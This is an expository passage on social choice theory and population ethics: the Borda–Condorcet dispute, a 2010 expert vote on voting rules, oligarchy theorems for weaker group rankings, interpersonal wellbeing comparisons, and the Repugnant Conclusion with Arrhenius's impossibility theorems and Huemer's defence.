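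The two camps also disagree about what a spoiler is. In the five-voter election, every voter places C immediately below B, which makes C what voting theorists call a clone of B. B's party could turn defeat into victory by nominating C. Holliday and Pacuit call a candidate a spoiler if they join the race and lose, but make someone else lose who would have won without them and whom a majority prefers to them. C meets this definition. Maskin has in mind candidates who split first-place votes, as Rubio does with Kasich, and C gets no first-place votes. So Maskin can say that modified IIA prevents spoilers while Holliday and Pacuit say that Borda's rule allows them, and neither is making a mathematical error.

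Maskin's argument about intensity is weaker here, because someone who knows that C is a copy of B learns little from seeing a voter rank C between B and A. Maskin answers that a society often has to choose its rule before it knows who the candidates will be, so it can't distinguish between them. This answer is less convincing if parties can choose their candidates with the rule in mind.

Saari's defence of the Borda count starts from symmetry. A hostile web page, *Prof. Donald G. Saari and his (sometimes wrong or wrongheaded) statements*, quotes a 2000 SIAM News summary of his argument. Saari thinks that three voters with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB should together produce a tie, and so should two voters with exactly opposite rankings. The Borda count passes both tests, but plurality fails the second, because two voters with the rankings ABC and CBA give A and C one first place each and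 B none.

Condorcet's approach also gives a tie when the voters in a cycle vote alone, but adding them to other voters can change the result. If six people join the five-voter election, two with each of the rankings ACB, CBA and BAC, each candidate gains six Borda points, so B still leads A by one. Head to head, however, B now beats A by six to five and C by seven to four, so B replaces A as the Condorcet winner. Saari's supporters object that six people whose votes amount to a tie have changed the winner. A supporter of Condorcet can reply that four of the six preferred B to A, so it's not surprising that they helped B.

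The philosopher Risse (2005), in *Why the Count de Borda Cannot Beat the Marquis de Condorcet*, argued that Saari's objections to majority rule and his case for Borda both fail. But Risse did not conclude that Condorcet's approach is better, because he thinks neither camp has arguments that could convince the other.

Later theorems have done little to change this. Maskin has a list of axioms that only the Borda count satisfies, and Holliday and Pacuit have a list that singles out Split Cycle. Dasgupta and Maskin found a list, including IIA and resistance to strategic voting, that singles out majority rule. As with Arrow's theorem, anyone who dislikes one of these results can reject an axiom on its list.

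### Twenty-two specialists vote

In the summer of 2010, specialists in voting procedures ended a workshop in Normandy with a vote on voting rules. Laslier (2011) reports the result in *And the loser is... Plurality Voting*. The participants were asked which rule their town should use to elect its mayor, and they could approve as many of 18 rules as they liked. Twenty-two people voted and one abstained. On average, the voters approved between three and four rules.

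| Rule | How it chooses a winner | Approvals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | Most voters approve the candidate | 15 | 68% |
| Alternative vote (instant runoff) | Eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices, repeatedly | 10 | 45% |
| Copeland | Most head-to-head wins | 9 | 41% |
| Kemeny | Top of the ranking that best matches voters' pairwise preferences | 8 | 36% |
| Two-round majority | Runoff between the top two, unless one has a majority | 6 | 27% |
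| Coombs | Eliminates the candidate whom most voters rank last, repeatedly | 6 | 27% |
| Simpson | Smallest worst loss head to head | 5 | 23% |
| Majority judgement | Highest median grade | 5 | 23% |
| Borda | Most points for places on ballots | 4 | 18% |
| Black | Condorcet winner if there is one, otherwise the Borda winner | 3 | 14% |
| Range voting | Highest average score | 2 | 9% |
| Nanson | Eliminates candidates with low Borda scores, repeatedly | 2 | 9% |
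| Leximin, top cycle, uncovered set | Various | 1 each | 5% each |
| Plurality | Most first choices | 0 | 0% |
| Fishburn, untrapped set | Various | 0 each | 0% each |

Nobody approved plurality, the main method of electing politicians in the United States and Britain. Two obscure rules also scored zero, so the score alone doesn't prove hostility. But about half the participants later wrote statements explaining their votes, and several were scathing about plurality. Vincent Merlin called it the worst system on the list, because it can elect a candidate who would lose to every other candidate head to head.

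The experts were all unwilling to recommend plurality for electing a mayor, but their agreement had limits. Nicholas Miller thought that plurality works perfectly well in most American general elections between parties, because those elections usually have only two serious candidates. Dan Felsenthal ranked all 18 rules and put plurality 14th, two places above approval voting, which won the workshop's vote.

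The vote was improvised, and some participants had a large electorate in mind while others were thinking of a city council. Approval voting won, and it was also the rule they used to vote. William Zwicker, who suggested using it, explained that he approved many rules partly because he couldn't decide and partly because this was the best way to make plurality look bad. Nicolaus Tideman thought approval voting was a reasonable way to measure general support for the rules, but wouldn't have used it to decide which was best. The result is good evidence of which rules these specialists found acceptable, but much weaker evidence of which they preferred.

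Laslier's favourite was range voting, which Felsenthal ranked last. Laslier thinks that if 49% of people strongly prefer one candidate and 51% slightly prefer another, the first is the better choice. Felsenthal thinks that the majority should prevail and that comparing the strength of different people's preferences is unacceptable. Florenz Plassmann, whose position was between theirs, argued that a minority with strong feelings should be able to persuade some of a nearly indifferent majority before the vote, so if it fails, the difference in intensity was probably smaller than it seemed.

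Many of them valued simplicity but disagreed about whether the alternative vote is simple enough. Merlin approved it partly because it is easy to explain. Antoinette Baujard rejected it because she wanted ordinary citizens to understand the count and take part in it, and Maurice Salles also doubted that nearly all voters would understand it. Surveys of voters could probably settle this disagreement, unlike the dispute over intensity.

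Evidence changed the mind of at least one participant, Miller, who wrote that he might have approved the alternative vote a year earlier but had come to think its problems were serious in practice as well as in theory.

### What simulations could settle

Researchers can also compare rules by simulating large numbers of elections. One common measure is Condorcet efficiency, how often a rule elects the Condorcet winner when there is one. Another is how often some group of voters could gain by misrepresenting its preferences.

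William Gehrlein, a workshop participant, thought such frequencies were the only practical way to choose, because anyone can invent an election in which a given rule behaves badly. He preferred rules that always elect the Condorcet winner, but because these can be hard to implement with many candidates, he was willing to recommend Borda's rule and some elimination rules, which have a reasonable chance of electing that winner and are easier to explain.

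However, Condorcet efficiency can't settle the dispute with Borda's supporters. Copeland, Kemeny, Simpson and Black all score 100% by definition, and someone who thinks the Condorcet winner is sometimes the wrong choice has no reason to want a perfect score. Laslier would rather know how often a rule elects the candidate with the greatest total benefit to voters. Researchers' choice of what to measure in a simulation can favour one camp.

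Resistance to manipulation is a fairer test, since both camps want it, but the results depend on how the simulated voters behave. Gehrlein complained that high estimates of the chance that manipulation changes the winner usually assume one group votes strategically while everyone else remains naive. If the others can react, that chance falls considerably. Merlin still worried that manipulation could spoil the results of Borda and range voting.

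By 2010, even researchers who did this work together favoured different rules. Plassmann's first choice was Black's rule, which, in his preliminary research with Tideman, seemed to avoid many voting paradoxes and produce very few ties. Tideman's guess was Simpson's rule. He wanted to judge rules by whether voters would trust them, how well they find the outcome with the greatest total benefit and how well they resist strategic voting, but he said the empirical work to justify his guess had not yet been done.

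Zwicker had never expected the workshop to reach even a loose consensus on a single rule. He hoped only that it could agree that plurality was terrible, and it more or less did. The participants' shared technical knowledge was enough to rule out plurality for this purpose, but not to rank the better rules, because they still disagreed about how much majorities, strength of preference and simplicity should count.

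## Accepting a weaker group ranking, or comparing people's wellbeing

Split Cycle relaxes both IIA and Arrow's demand for a complete and transitive group ranking. Other theorists tried to keep IIA and relax only the demand on the ranking. In 1954 the economist James Buchanan criticised Arrow for expecting groups to be rational as individuals are. Arrow later answered that transitivity makes a group's final choice independent of the path taken to it. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Charles Plott showed in 1973 that a weaker requirement, quasi-transitivity, is enough to ensure this.

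### Ties that do not add up

Quasi-transitivity requires only that if the group strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it strictly prefers X to Z. The group can still rank X equal to Y, and Y equal to Z, while preferring X to Z. Individuals can have preferences like this too. Someone who can't taste a single grain of sugar is indifferent between each cup of coffee and the next in a long series where each cup has one more grain, but not between the first cup and the last.

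Suppose Ann ranks three options ABC and Ben ranks them CAB, and they agree to rank one option above another only when both prefer it.

| Pair | Ann prefers | Ben prefers | Ranking if disagreements count as ties | Ranking if disagreements count as gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | A | A above B | A above B |
| B and C | B | C | Tie | Unranked |
| A and C | A | C | Tie | Unranked |

The Pareto extension rule treats disagreements as ties. Every pair then has a result, but the group's preferences are quasi-transitive and not transitive, because B ties with C and C ties with A while A is above B. The strong Pareto rule leaves those pairs unranked instead, which makes the ranking transitive but incomplete.

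Under both versions, Ann has a veto. As long as she prefers A to C, C can't rank above A, and Ben can keep A from ranking above C in the same way. This is worse in a larger group, where Ann's preference keeps C from ranking above A even if the other 99 people prefer C.

Sen found in 1969 that a quasi-transitive rule could satisfy all of Arrow's other axioms, but he admitted that few people would like the one he had found. In *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, a paper that dates from 1969, Gibbard (2014) proved that any rule that satisfies unrestricted domain, weak Pareto and IIA, and always produces complete and quasi-transitive group preferences, is a "liberum veto oligarchy". He named it after the right of any single member of the old Polish parliament to block its decisions. If all the oligarchs prefer X to Y, so does society, and if some prefer X and others prefer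 Y, the two tie. An Arrovian dictator is an oligarchy of one. The philosopher Frederic Schick had proposed dropping transitive indifference to solve Arrow's dilemma, and Gibbard replied that this leads to another dilemma "as embarrassing as Arrow's".

The proof is much like Arrow's. By weak Pareto, the coalition of all voters is decisive, so there must be a smallest decisive coalition. Suppose it consists of Ann and Ben, and suppose Ben could overrule Ann, so that society ranks Y above X when she prefers X and he prefers Y. Let W be a third option. Ann's ranking is XWY, Ben's is YXW, and everyone else prefers W to Y. Ann and Ben both prefer X to W, so society ranks X above W. Since society also ranks Y above X, it must rank Y above W, even though only Ben prefers Y to W. By the spreading argument, Ben is then decisive alone, which contradicts the assumption that the smallest decisive coalition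 has two members. So Ben can't overrule Ann, and by the same reasoning she can't overrule him.

Arrow's proof yields a dictator because completeness and full transitivity together imply that any decisive coalition of two or more people contains a smaller decisive one. If we relax either requirement, the smallest decisive coalition can be any size.

### Leaving disagreements unranked

Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, kept transitivity and dropped completeness. The result is again an oligarchy, but when the oligarchs disagree about two options, those options are unranked instead of tied. Eisermann (2006), in *Arrovian Juntas*, calls such a group a junta and shows that it can have an elaborate internal hierarchy.

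If the rule must treat everyone alike, the oligarchy has to include the whole society. With a slightly stronger Pareto axiom, the only rule left is the strong Pareto rule, which Ann and Ben used in the last column of the table. Weymark describes the choice as a trade-off between spreading power and ranking as many pairs as possible. The share of pairs ranked falls quickly as the oligarchy grows. If each oligarch is equally likely to prefer either of two options, independently of the others, two oligarchs will agree about half of all pairs, but ten will agree about only one pair in 512.

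Weymark shows that when no individual is indifferent between any two options, the same options are unbeaten whether disagreements produce ties or gaps. A and C, for example, are unbeaten in both versions of Ann and Ben's ranking. If C improves slightly but Ann still prefers A, the gap between A and C remains, like the one between the two careers in Thornley's example. The tie also remains, because this rule's ties are not transitive.

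### Forbidding only cycles

Acyclicity is weaker still. It forbids only cycles of strict preference, so a group may prefer A to B and B to C while A ties with C. With a finite number of options, acyclicity guarantees that at least one is unbeaten.

Some acyclic rules give nobody a veto. Suppose 100 people face three options, and one option ranks above another only if at least 67 people prefer it. A cycle would need 67 votes for each of its three links, or 201 in all. A person with a transitive ranking can support at most two of the links, so there are at most 200 votes and no cycle can form. But the threshold has to rise with the number of options. It is 91 votes with ten options and 100 votes with a hundred options, at which point everyone has a veto.

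Blair and Pollak (1982), in *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules*, proved that the problem extends beyond supermajority rules. If there are more options than people, any acyclic rule that satisfies unrestricted domain, IIA and weak Pareto must let somebody veto some pairs of options. The share of pairs this person can veto approaches 100% as the number of options grows.

Even with three options, the 67-vote rule produces many ties. Two options tie when the vote is 60 to 40, and they still tie if six people switch to the larger side. In 1972 the economists Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein proved that the veto returns if we add May's requirement of positive responsiveness, under which one voter's change of mind is enough to break a tie. As Ferejohn and Grether (1977) report in *Some new impossibility theorems*, there must then be a person whose preference for X over Y guarantees that X ranks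 at least as high as Y.

A defender of acyclic rules could reasonably have objected that requiring a single changed vote to break a tie is too strict. Duggan (2016), in *Limits of acyclic voting*, made this objection much weaker by showing that somebody still has a veto even if a tie must break only when roughly a third of all voters reverse their preferences in the same direction. The 67-vote rule fails even this weaker requirement. If 66 people prefer Y to X and the other 34 are indifferent, the options tie, and they still tie if 33 of the 66 switch to preferring X.

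Many theorems about acyclic rules assume more options than people, which suits a small committee better than a national electorate. *Acyclic choice and group veto* (1985) avoids this assumption by considering vetoes held by groups as well as individuals.

Arrow's theorem doesn't show what is lost by accepting a weaker group ranking, but these later theorems show it fairly precisely. Whether vetoes are acceptable depends on the setting. Many criminal juries must be unanimous, and each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council has a veto. But in an election, a rule that lets one voter block all the others is hardly better than a dictatorship, which is what Arrow found, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers quasi-transitivity an unpromising way out. The later theorems fairly clearly make this escape from Arrow's theorem look worse.

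Gibbard draws a more radical conclusion in another paper from the same year, *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions* (2014). He traces the impossibility mainly to a conflict between independence and what he calls fixity, the requirement that a group must choose according to one preference relation that stays the same whatever options are available. He thinks Arrow's argument for ignoring unavailable options removes the reason for wanting such a relation.

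### Why Arrow excluded comparisons of wellbeing

A veto seems especially perverse when the person using it has little at stake. Ann might prefer A on a whim while the other 99 people would lose their homes if A were chosen. Arrow's framework doesn't take this difference in stakes into account.

Arrow left out strength of preference because he thought there was no meaningful way to use it. He called a person's utility "a psychic magnitude in his mind" and saw no sense in adding it to somebody else's. Even if we could measure how strongly Ann prefers A, we would not know how strong Ben's opposite preference must be to outweigh hers.

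This was a common view among economists by then, largely because of Lionel Robbins. He argued in the 1930s that we can observe which of two things a person chooses, but we can't determine by observation whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. In 1938 he recalled a story about an official who tried to explain Bentham's utilitarianism to a Brahmin. The Brahmin objected that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but could not see how to prove him wrong scientifically. He was willing to assume that people have equal capacities for satisfaction, but he thought the reason for doing so was ethical, not scientific.

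The economist John Harsanyi replied in 1955 that comparisons of wellbeing have a factual basis. We make them constantly, by imagining ourselves in another person's place and allowing for differences in upbringing and temperament. If two people are alike in every observable way, he thought we had no good reason to suppose that one of them secretly feels ten times as much. This is a good answer to the Brahmin if his only evidence is his caste. It helps less when people's circumstances and behaviour differ a great deal, because we then have to decide which differences matter.

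Mongin (1994) lists this as one of Harsanyi's three main arguments for utilitarianism. Another is based on what an impartial observer would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone in society. Harsanyi assumed that the observer would maximise their expected wellbeing, and so choose the society with the highest average. The third is a theorem. If individuals and society all follow the standard axioms for choice under risk, and society respects unanimous preferences, then society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem doesn't supply the weights, so it can't replace comparisons between people.

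In reply, Sen built a framework in which theorists could study different kinds of comparison separately. Each person has a number for their wellbeing under each option, and a rule turns these numbers into a group ranking. Theorists then specify how much of the information in the numbers is meaningful.

| | Ann's wellbeing | Ben's wellbeing | Total | Worst-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 10 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
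| Policy Y | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

Utilitarianism ranks policies by total wellbeing, so it picks X. Leximin picks Y because it ranks policies by the wellbeing of the worst-off person, breaking ties by the next worst off, and so on. The philosopher John Rawls endorsed a rule of this form, but applied it to goods such as income and opportunities instead of wellbeing.

Neither rule works if comparisons between people are meaningless, because we could then change the scale of Ben's numbers without changing Ann's. If we multiply Ben's numbers by ten, the total becomes 20 under X and 44 under Y, so utilitarianism switches to Y. If we instead add ten to each of his original numbers, the worst-off person has 10 under X and 4 under Y, so leximin switches to X.

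For the same reason, measuring how strongly each person feels does not by itself avoid Arrow's theorem, as Sen proved in 1970. IIA allows the ranking of X and Y to depend only on each person's numbers for those two policies. Without comparisons between people, we can stretch and shift any two numbers into any other two in the same order, so the ranking can use only the order in which each person places X and Y, as in Arrow's original theorem.

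Sen also argued that people's wellbeing can be partly comparable. Moving from Y to X gives Ann 6 units and costs Ben 3, so it raises total wellbeing as long as one of Ben's units is worth less than two of Ann's. We may not know the exact exchange rate, but if every plausible rate is below two, X is better. If plausible rates run from one to three, the policies are unranked. In Sen's best-known example, we can be confident that the other Romans lost more from the burning of Rome than the emperor Nero gained, without knowing exactly how to convert his wellbeing into theirs. The resulting rankings are incomplete, but they can cover many cases in which people disagree, all of which Ann and Ben's rule leaves unranked.

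### Which comparisons lead to which rule

The two most important kinds of comparison here are between people's gains and losses (Ann gains twice as much from X as Ben loses) and between their levels of wellbeing (Ann is better off under X than Ben is under Y). The economists Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers worked out which rules each kind permits.

If only gains are comparable, we can add any fixed amount to all of Ben's numbers without changing the ranking. We can then show in two steps that X must be better than Y.

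1. Compare Y, which gives Ann and Ben 4 each, with a policy that gives them 7 and 1. Subtracting 4 from Ann's numbers and 1 from Ben's turns this into a comparison of 0 and 3 with 3 and 0. These differ only in who gets what, so a rule that treats people equally must call them a tie.
2. X gives Ann 10 and Ben 1. That is better for Ann than 7 and 1 and no worse for Ben, so X is better than a policy that ties with Y.

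The same reasoning applies to other numbers and leads to utilitarianism. In *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) also prove a version that doesn't assume equal treatment. In that version, there is some fixed set of weights such that one policy must rank above another whenever its weighted total is higher. Putting all the weight on one person gives a dictatorship, and requiring equal treatment makes the weights equal.

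If only levels are comparable, we can rescale the numbers in any way that preserves their order, as long as we rescale everyone's in the same way, so the size of a gain means nothing. Suppose policy Z gives Ann 3 and Ben 2. Compared with X, Z is better for Ben and worse for Ann, and Ann is better off than Ben under both. We could raise Ann's 10 under X to a million or lower it to 3.1, and the group ranking of X and Z would have to stay the same. So the same side must win every such conflict, unless they always tie. A modest axiom called minimal equity requires that the best-off person does not always win. Z must therefore be at least as good as X. Y is better than Z for both Ann and Ben, so Y is better than X.

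Both arguments assume that only the wellbeing numbers matter to the ranking. This follows from unrestricted domain, IIA and a Pareto axiom that makes two options tie when everyone is equally well off under both. Almost the same axioms produce X or Y, depending on which comparisons of wellbeing we allow.

If we could compare levels of wellbeing but not gains, we would have a strong argument for leximin, but it's not obvious why we could make one kind of comparison and not the other. Maskin, in *A Theorem on Utilitarianism*, calls the opposite assumption, that only gains are comparable, "somewhat arbitrary". What we can compare also depends on what we mean by wellbeing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that private feelings are harder to compare than resources. We could instead compare how fully people's desires are satisfied, but then someone content with cheap food may count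 as no better off than someone satisfied only by caviar, which seems an unfair basis for policy.

When both kinds of comparison are meaningful, the axioms allow both rules. Robert Deschamps and Gevers proved in 1978 that a rule satisfying equal treatment, minimal equity and a few other axioms must be either leximin or utilitarian, though a utilitarian rule may break ties between equal totals in various ways. One of the other axioms, separability, requires a rule to ignore how well off people are if the choice doesn't affect them.

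Maskin derived utilitarianism in this setting by adding continuity, which rules out reversals caused by tiny changes in wellbeing. Leximin violates continuity. It ranks a policy that gives Ann 5 and Ben 4 above one that gives Ann 10 and Ben 3.99, and it would still do so if the second policy gave Ben 3.9999. If the second policy gave Ben 4, the ranking would flip, because Ben would be equally well off under both policies and Ann would be better off under the second. A supporter of leximin can accept this, since the rule is meant to give absolute priority to the worst off. Anyone who finds that priority excessive already had a reason to reject leximin before Maskin's theorem.

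### A way out that moves the disagreement

Comparing people's wellbeing does avoid Arrow's conclusion. Utilitarianism and leximin both satisfy his axioms once we restate them for wellbeing numbers, and neither makes anyone a dictator. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, call richer information the most promising way out. Wellbeing comparisons are better suited to judging policies than to running elections, because voters can exaggerate their wellbeing or their losses and a returning officer has no good way to check. So D'Aspremont and Gevers imagine an ethical observer, perhaps an ordinary citizen, trying to decide which outcome would be better.

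That observer still has to choose a rule. Leximin would rank Y above X even if Y gave Ann and Ben only 1.01 each, so that Ann lost almost 9 units for Ben to gain a hundredth of one. Under utilitarianism, lowering Ben from 4 to 0 would be an improvement if it raised Ann from 4 to 8.1. Prioritarianism is a compromise that adds up wellbeing after shrinking the larger numbers, for example by taking roots. With square roots, X wins by 4.16 to 4, but with fourth roots, Y wins by 2.83 to 2.78. Prioritarianism needs richer information than the other two rules because it depends on where zero lies on the scale, and the observer must still decide how much extra weight to give the badly off.

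Two utilitarians can also disagree about X and Y if the numbers in the table are incomes and they have to work out wellbeing from them. X has the higher total wellbeing if wellbeing is the square root of income, and Y does if it is the logarithm. D'Aspremont and Gevers treat the choice of formula as partly a value judgment about inequality, on which perfectly rational observers can disagree completely. They think the theory can often show which value judgments are compatible, but can do little to resolve such a disagreement.

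## Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion, or paying to avoid it

Utilitarianism and leximin, as described so far, compare outcomes in which the same people exist. But decisions about climate policy or family planning affect how many people will ever live. A larger population can have more wellbeing in total but less per person, and philosophers disagree about which matters more.

### The mere addition paradox

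The philosopher Derek Parfit set out the problem in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. In the table below, numbers stand for wellbeing over a whole life. A life at 100 is wonderful, and any life above zero is worth living.

| Population | Who is in it | Total wellbeing | Average wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| A+ | 1 million at 100 and 1 million at 10 | 110 million | 55 |
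| B | 2 million at 60 | 120 million | 60 |

A+ seems at least as good as A, because it only adds people whose lives are worth living and whose existence harms nobody. B has the same number of people as A+, with higher total and average welfare and no inequality, so it seems better than A+. If so, B is better than A by transitivity, although many people would say that A is better.

B may not sound so bad, but we can repeat the two steps. In each round, we double the population by adding people with a tenth of the existing people's wellbeing, and then put everyone at 60% of the level the existing people had at the start of the round. After nine rounds there are 512 million people at a level of about 1, and by transitivity this population is better than A. Since A could have been any size, we have reached the Repugnant Conclusion.

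Parfit noticed that A+ might be not worse than A without being better or equally good, in which case B need not be better than A. *In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008) avoids this problem by making the original people slightly better off when the new ones are added. It starts with 1 million people at 100, a total of 100 million. The second population has the same people at 101 and another 99 million at 1, for a total of 200 million. The third has all 100 million people at 3, for a total of 300 million. The first change benefits all the original people and adds only lives worth living. The second raises the total and the average and removes all inequality. Two comparisons are therefore enough to show that 100 million people at 3 are better than 1 million at 100.

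### One of Arrhenius's theorems

A defender of A might reply that these arguments assume too much about totals and averages. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved a series of impossibility theorems from weaker axioms. His second theorem is the easiest to state, and Thomas gives a short proof of it in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*. The theorem assumes transitivity and four other axioms.

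| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Egalitarian Dominance | If two populations are the same size and each is perfectly equal, the one with higher wellbeing is better |
| Dominance Addition | If we make everyone in a population better off and add people whose lives are worth living, the result is at least as good |
| Inequality Aversion | Take any high, middle and low level of wellbeing, and any number of people at the high level. There is some number of people at the low level such that moving everyone to the middle level would be at least as good |
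| Quality Condition | Some population with very high wellbeing is at least as good as any population with very low positive wellbeing |

The Quality Condition rules out the Repugnant Conclusion. The proof that it conflicts with the other axioms starts with any very happy population, such as 1 million people at welfare level 100.

1. Raise these people to 101 and add a huge number of people at 1. By Dominance Addition, the result is at least as good.
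2. Move everyone to 2. If we added enough people in the first step, Inequality Aversion makes this at least as good again.
3. Raise everyone from 2 to 3. By Egalitarian Dominance, this is better.

By transitivity, a large population at 3 is better than 1 million people at 100. The same argument works for any other happy population, so no happy population can satisfy the Quality Condition.

Inequality Aversion doesn't specify how many people must gain. A utilitarian would accept 1 million people falling from welfare level 101 to 2 only if at least 99 million others rose from 1 to 2. Someone who cares much more about excellent lives could insist on 99 billion, and the proof would still work. To block it, they would have to say that no number of small gains could make up for the loss.

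Thomas explains why this is hard to maintain. We can get from 101 to 2 in many tiny steps, each worth about as much to a person as a gram of chocolate. If no number of small gains can outweigh the whole loss, it seems the same is true of at least one of these steps. Some of Arrhenius's later theorems replace Inequality Aversion with an axiom about single steps like these.

### What the total, average and critical-level views give up

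The total view, which ranks populations by total wellbeing, satisfies every axiom in the table except the Quality Condition. Its supporters therefore have to accept the Repugnant Conclusion.

The average view gives up Dominance Addition, because adding people can lower the average even if everyone who already existed gains. It ranks A first, B second and A+ last. It also implies that adding people whose lives are not worth living can be better than adding people whose lives are worth living. Arrhenius (2000) named this the Sadistic Conclusion in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*. If we add 1 million people at 10 to A, the average falls to 55. If we instead add 100,000 people in torment, at −100, the average falls only to about 82, so the average view ranks adding the tormented people as better.

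Parfit also objected to the average view because whether a new child raises the average depends on how well off everyone else has been, including the ancient Egyptians. He thought it absurd that research in Egyptology could bear on whether to have children.

The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson proposed critical-level utilitarianism, which subtracts a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's wellbeing before adding up. With a critical level of zero, this is the total view. *Revisiting variable-value population principles* explains that critical-level utilitarianism avoids the Repugnant Conclusion only if the critical level is positive. If it is 20, A scores 80 million, A+ scores 70 million and B scores 80 million. Adding people at 10 makes the outcome worse, so the paradox's first step, from A to A+, fails.

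But adding people with welfare between 0 and 20 now lowers the score, even though their lives are worth living. Adding one person at −10 lowers it by 30, while adding ten people at 15 lowers it by 50. So it is better to add the one person whose life is not worth living, which is again the Sadistic Conclusion.

A stronger version also follows, in which the view ranks a million people in torment, at −100, above 121 million people at 19, because the first population scores −120 million and the second −121 million. Arrhenius gives a further problem that involves no suffering. Ten people at 10 score −100 and thirty people at 15 score −150, so the view ranks the larger population as worse, although that population is perfectly equal and has higher total and average welfare.

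Other philosophers and economists tried to combine the total and average views. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng described a theory that multiplies average wellbeing by a number that rises with population size but levels off. It behaves like the total view when populations are small and like the average view when they are large. One of Arrhenius's examples starts with one person at wellbeing 100. Adding two people at 1 gives a value of about 92, and adding one person at −1 gives about 94, so the theory implies the Sadistic Conclusion too.

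The philosopher Theodore Sider described a theory that gives full weight to the best-off person's wellbeing and less to that of each person further down. It avoids the Repugnant Conclusion and never counts adding a life worth living as making things worse. However, it can favour an unequal outcome over an equal one with a higher total. If the second person's wellbeing counts for 90% as much as the first's, two people at 50 score 95, while one at 60 and another at 39 score 95.1.

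*Revisiting variable-value population principles* reports a proof by Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson that, under a mild technical condition, no theory that ranks populations of the same size by total wellbeing can avoid both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusions. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) argues that a class of theories does avoid both, without dropping the standard axioms of population economics.

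Such theories still have to give something up, because Arrhenius's theorem of 2000 covers every complete and transitive ranking based on wellbeing. If a ranking avoids both conclusions, then either it sometimes favours an unequal population over a perfectly equal one of the same size with a higher average, as Sider's theory does, or it violates one of three modest axioms:

- If two populations are the same size and everyone in the first is better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
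- If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than everyone else, it is at least as bad to add a larger number who are worse off still.
- Adding enough wonderful lives and one life slightly below zero is at least as good as adding the same number of lives barely worth living.

Ranking populations by their worst-off member, for example, avoids all the unwelcome conclusions but violates the last of these axioms, because one slightly bad life would outweigh billions of wonderful ones.

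### The case for accepting it

Huemer thinks philosophers should stop trying to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. He points out that every theory designed to avoid it has implications that are harder to believe, and that the theorems show future theories will too. The case for the Quality Condition is mainly the intuition that a small, very happy population is better than a huge one whose lives are barely worth living. If we have to give up one intuition, Huemer thinks it should be this one, because it conflicts with several others, has little independent support and could easily result from a bias.

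Huemer defends his first step, from 1 million people at 100 to the larger population with those people at 101 and the added people at 1, by arguing that everyone who would exist in either population has a selfish reason to prefer the larger one. Critics object that people who never exist do not miss out on anything. Huemer replies that even if we count only the original million, the larger population is better, because each of them gains a unit.

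He then gives four reasons to distrust the intuition.

One is that when we compare two populations, we tend to imagine living in each. We would rather be at 100 than at 3, but this ignores how many people get to live at all. The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö proposed a fairer thought experiment, in which we compare a small chance of living in the happy population, and otherwise ceasing to exist, with the certainty of living in the large one. With Huemer's numbers, we might compare a 1% chance of a life at 100 with a guaranteed life at 3.

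Huemer also argues, following the philosopher John Broome, that nobody can properly imagine such large numbers of people. A billion years of pleasure feels hardly more attractive than a million, although we know it is a thousand times as long. Our feelings about a population therefore reflect how well its members live much more than its size. The large population is supposed to be better because of its size, so our intuition is biased against it.

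His third reason is that people underestimate what small amounts add up to. If we could fold a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick in half fifty times, it would be about 18 million miles thick, but most people's guesses are far too low. Someone who thinks that no number of mild headaches could be as bad as one death may be making the same kind of error. If small harms could never add up to something as bad as a death, society should accept any amount of inconvenience to save one life, but few people want to lower speed limits drastically.

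Finally, a life only just worth living is hard to imagine. We might picture a life at −1 when we mean one at 2. Tännsjö thinks that even privileged people in rich countries typically have lives only barely worth living. If so, the people in the large population might be much like the people we know. Huemer reports that some people find this view far more plausible than others do. Even if Tännsjö is right about actual lives, the total view implies the Repugnant Conclusion for any level above zero, so a critic can imagine lives somewhat worse than ours but still worth living.

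Huemer's argument about large numbers has attracted the most detailed criticism. Mogensen (2022) reviews evidence that people respond weakly to increases in the number of lives at stake, that the brain's basic number systems are limited, and that single victims move us more than groups do, but finds the case for distrusting our intuitions about large numbers unconvincing. The argument may also be a problem for supporters of the Repugnant Conclusion, since Inequality Aversion is itself a claim about what some enormous number of small gains can outweigh. This is less of a problem for Huemer's own proof, because it compares two populations of the same size, and the better one has higher total and average welfare and more equality.

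Another of Huemer's arguments doesn't depend on large numbers. Suppose Jon and Mary have two children and are considering a third. The child would have a good life but make the parents slightly worse off, and a friend says it would be better not to have the child. They have a daughter, Sally. Twenty years later, at a family dinner, the friend says it would have been better if Sally had never been born. Most people would accept the first remark and be appalled by the second, although it is the same judgment in the past tense. Huemer takes this to show that we undervalue people who do not exist yet. The second remark probably appals people partly because it is cruel, but that doesn't make it false.

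Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion also doesn't avoid impossibility, because Arrhenius proved a theorem that replaces the Quality Condition with a weaker condition. In *The impossibility of a satisfactory population ethics* (2011), he explains that he made the change because some theorists had accepted the Repugnant Conclusion. In Thomas's reconstruction, one of the theorems leads to the Very Repugnant Conclusion, according to which, for any population of very happy people and any number of people in torment, it would be better to have the tormented people together with enough people whose lives are barely worth living than to have the very happy population.

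The total view implies this as well. A million people at 100 have a total welfare of 100 million, while a million people at −100 and 300 million at 1 have a total of 200 million. Huemer's doubts about large numbers apply here too. But the intuition against this conclusion is harder to attribute to selfishness or to a failure to imagine mediocre lives, since much of what seems wrong is the torment.

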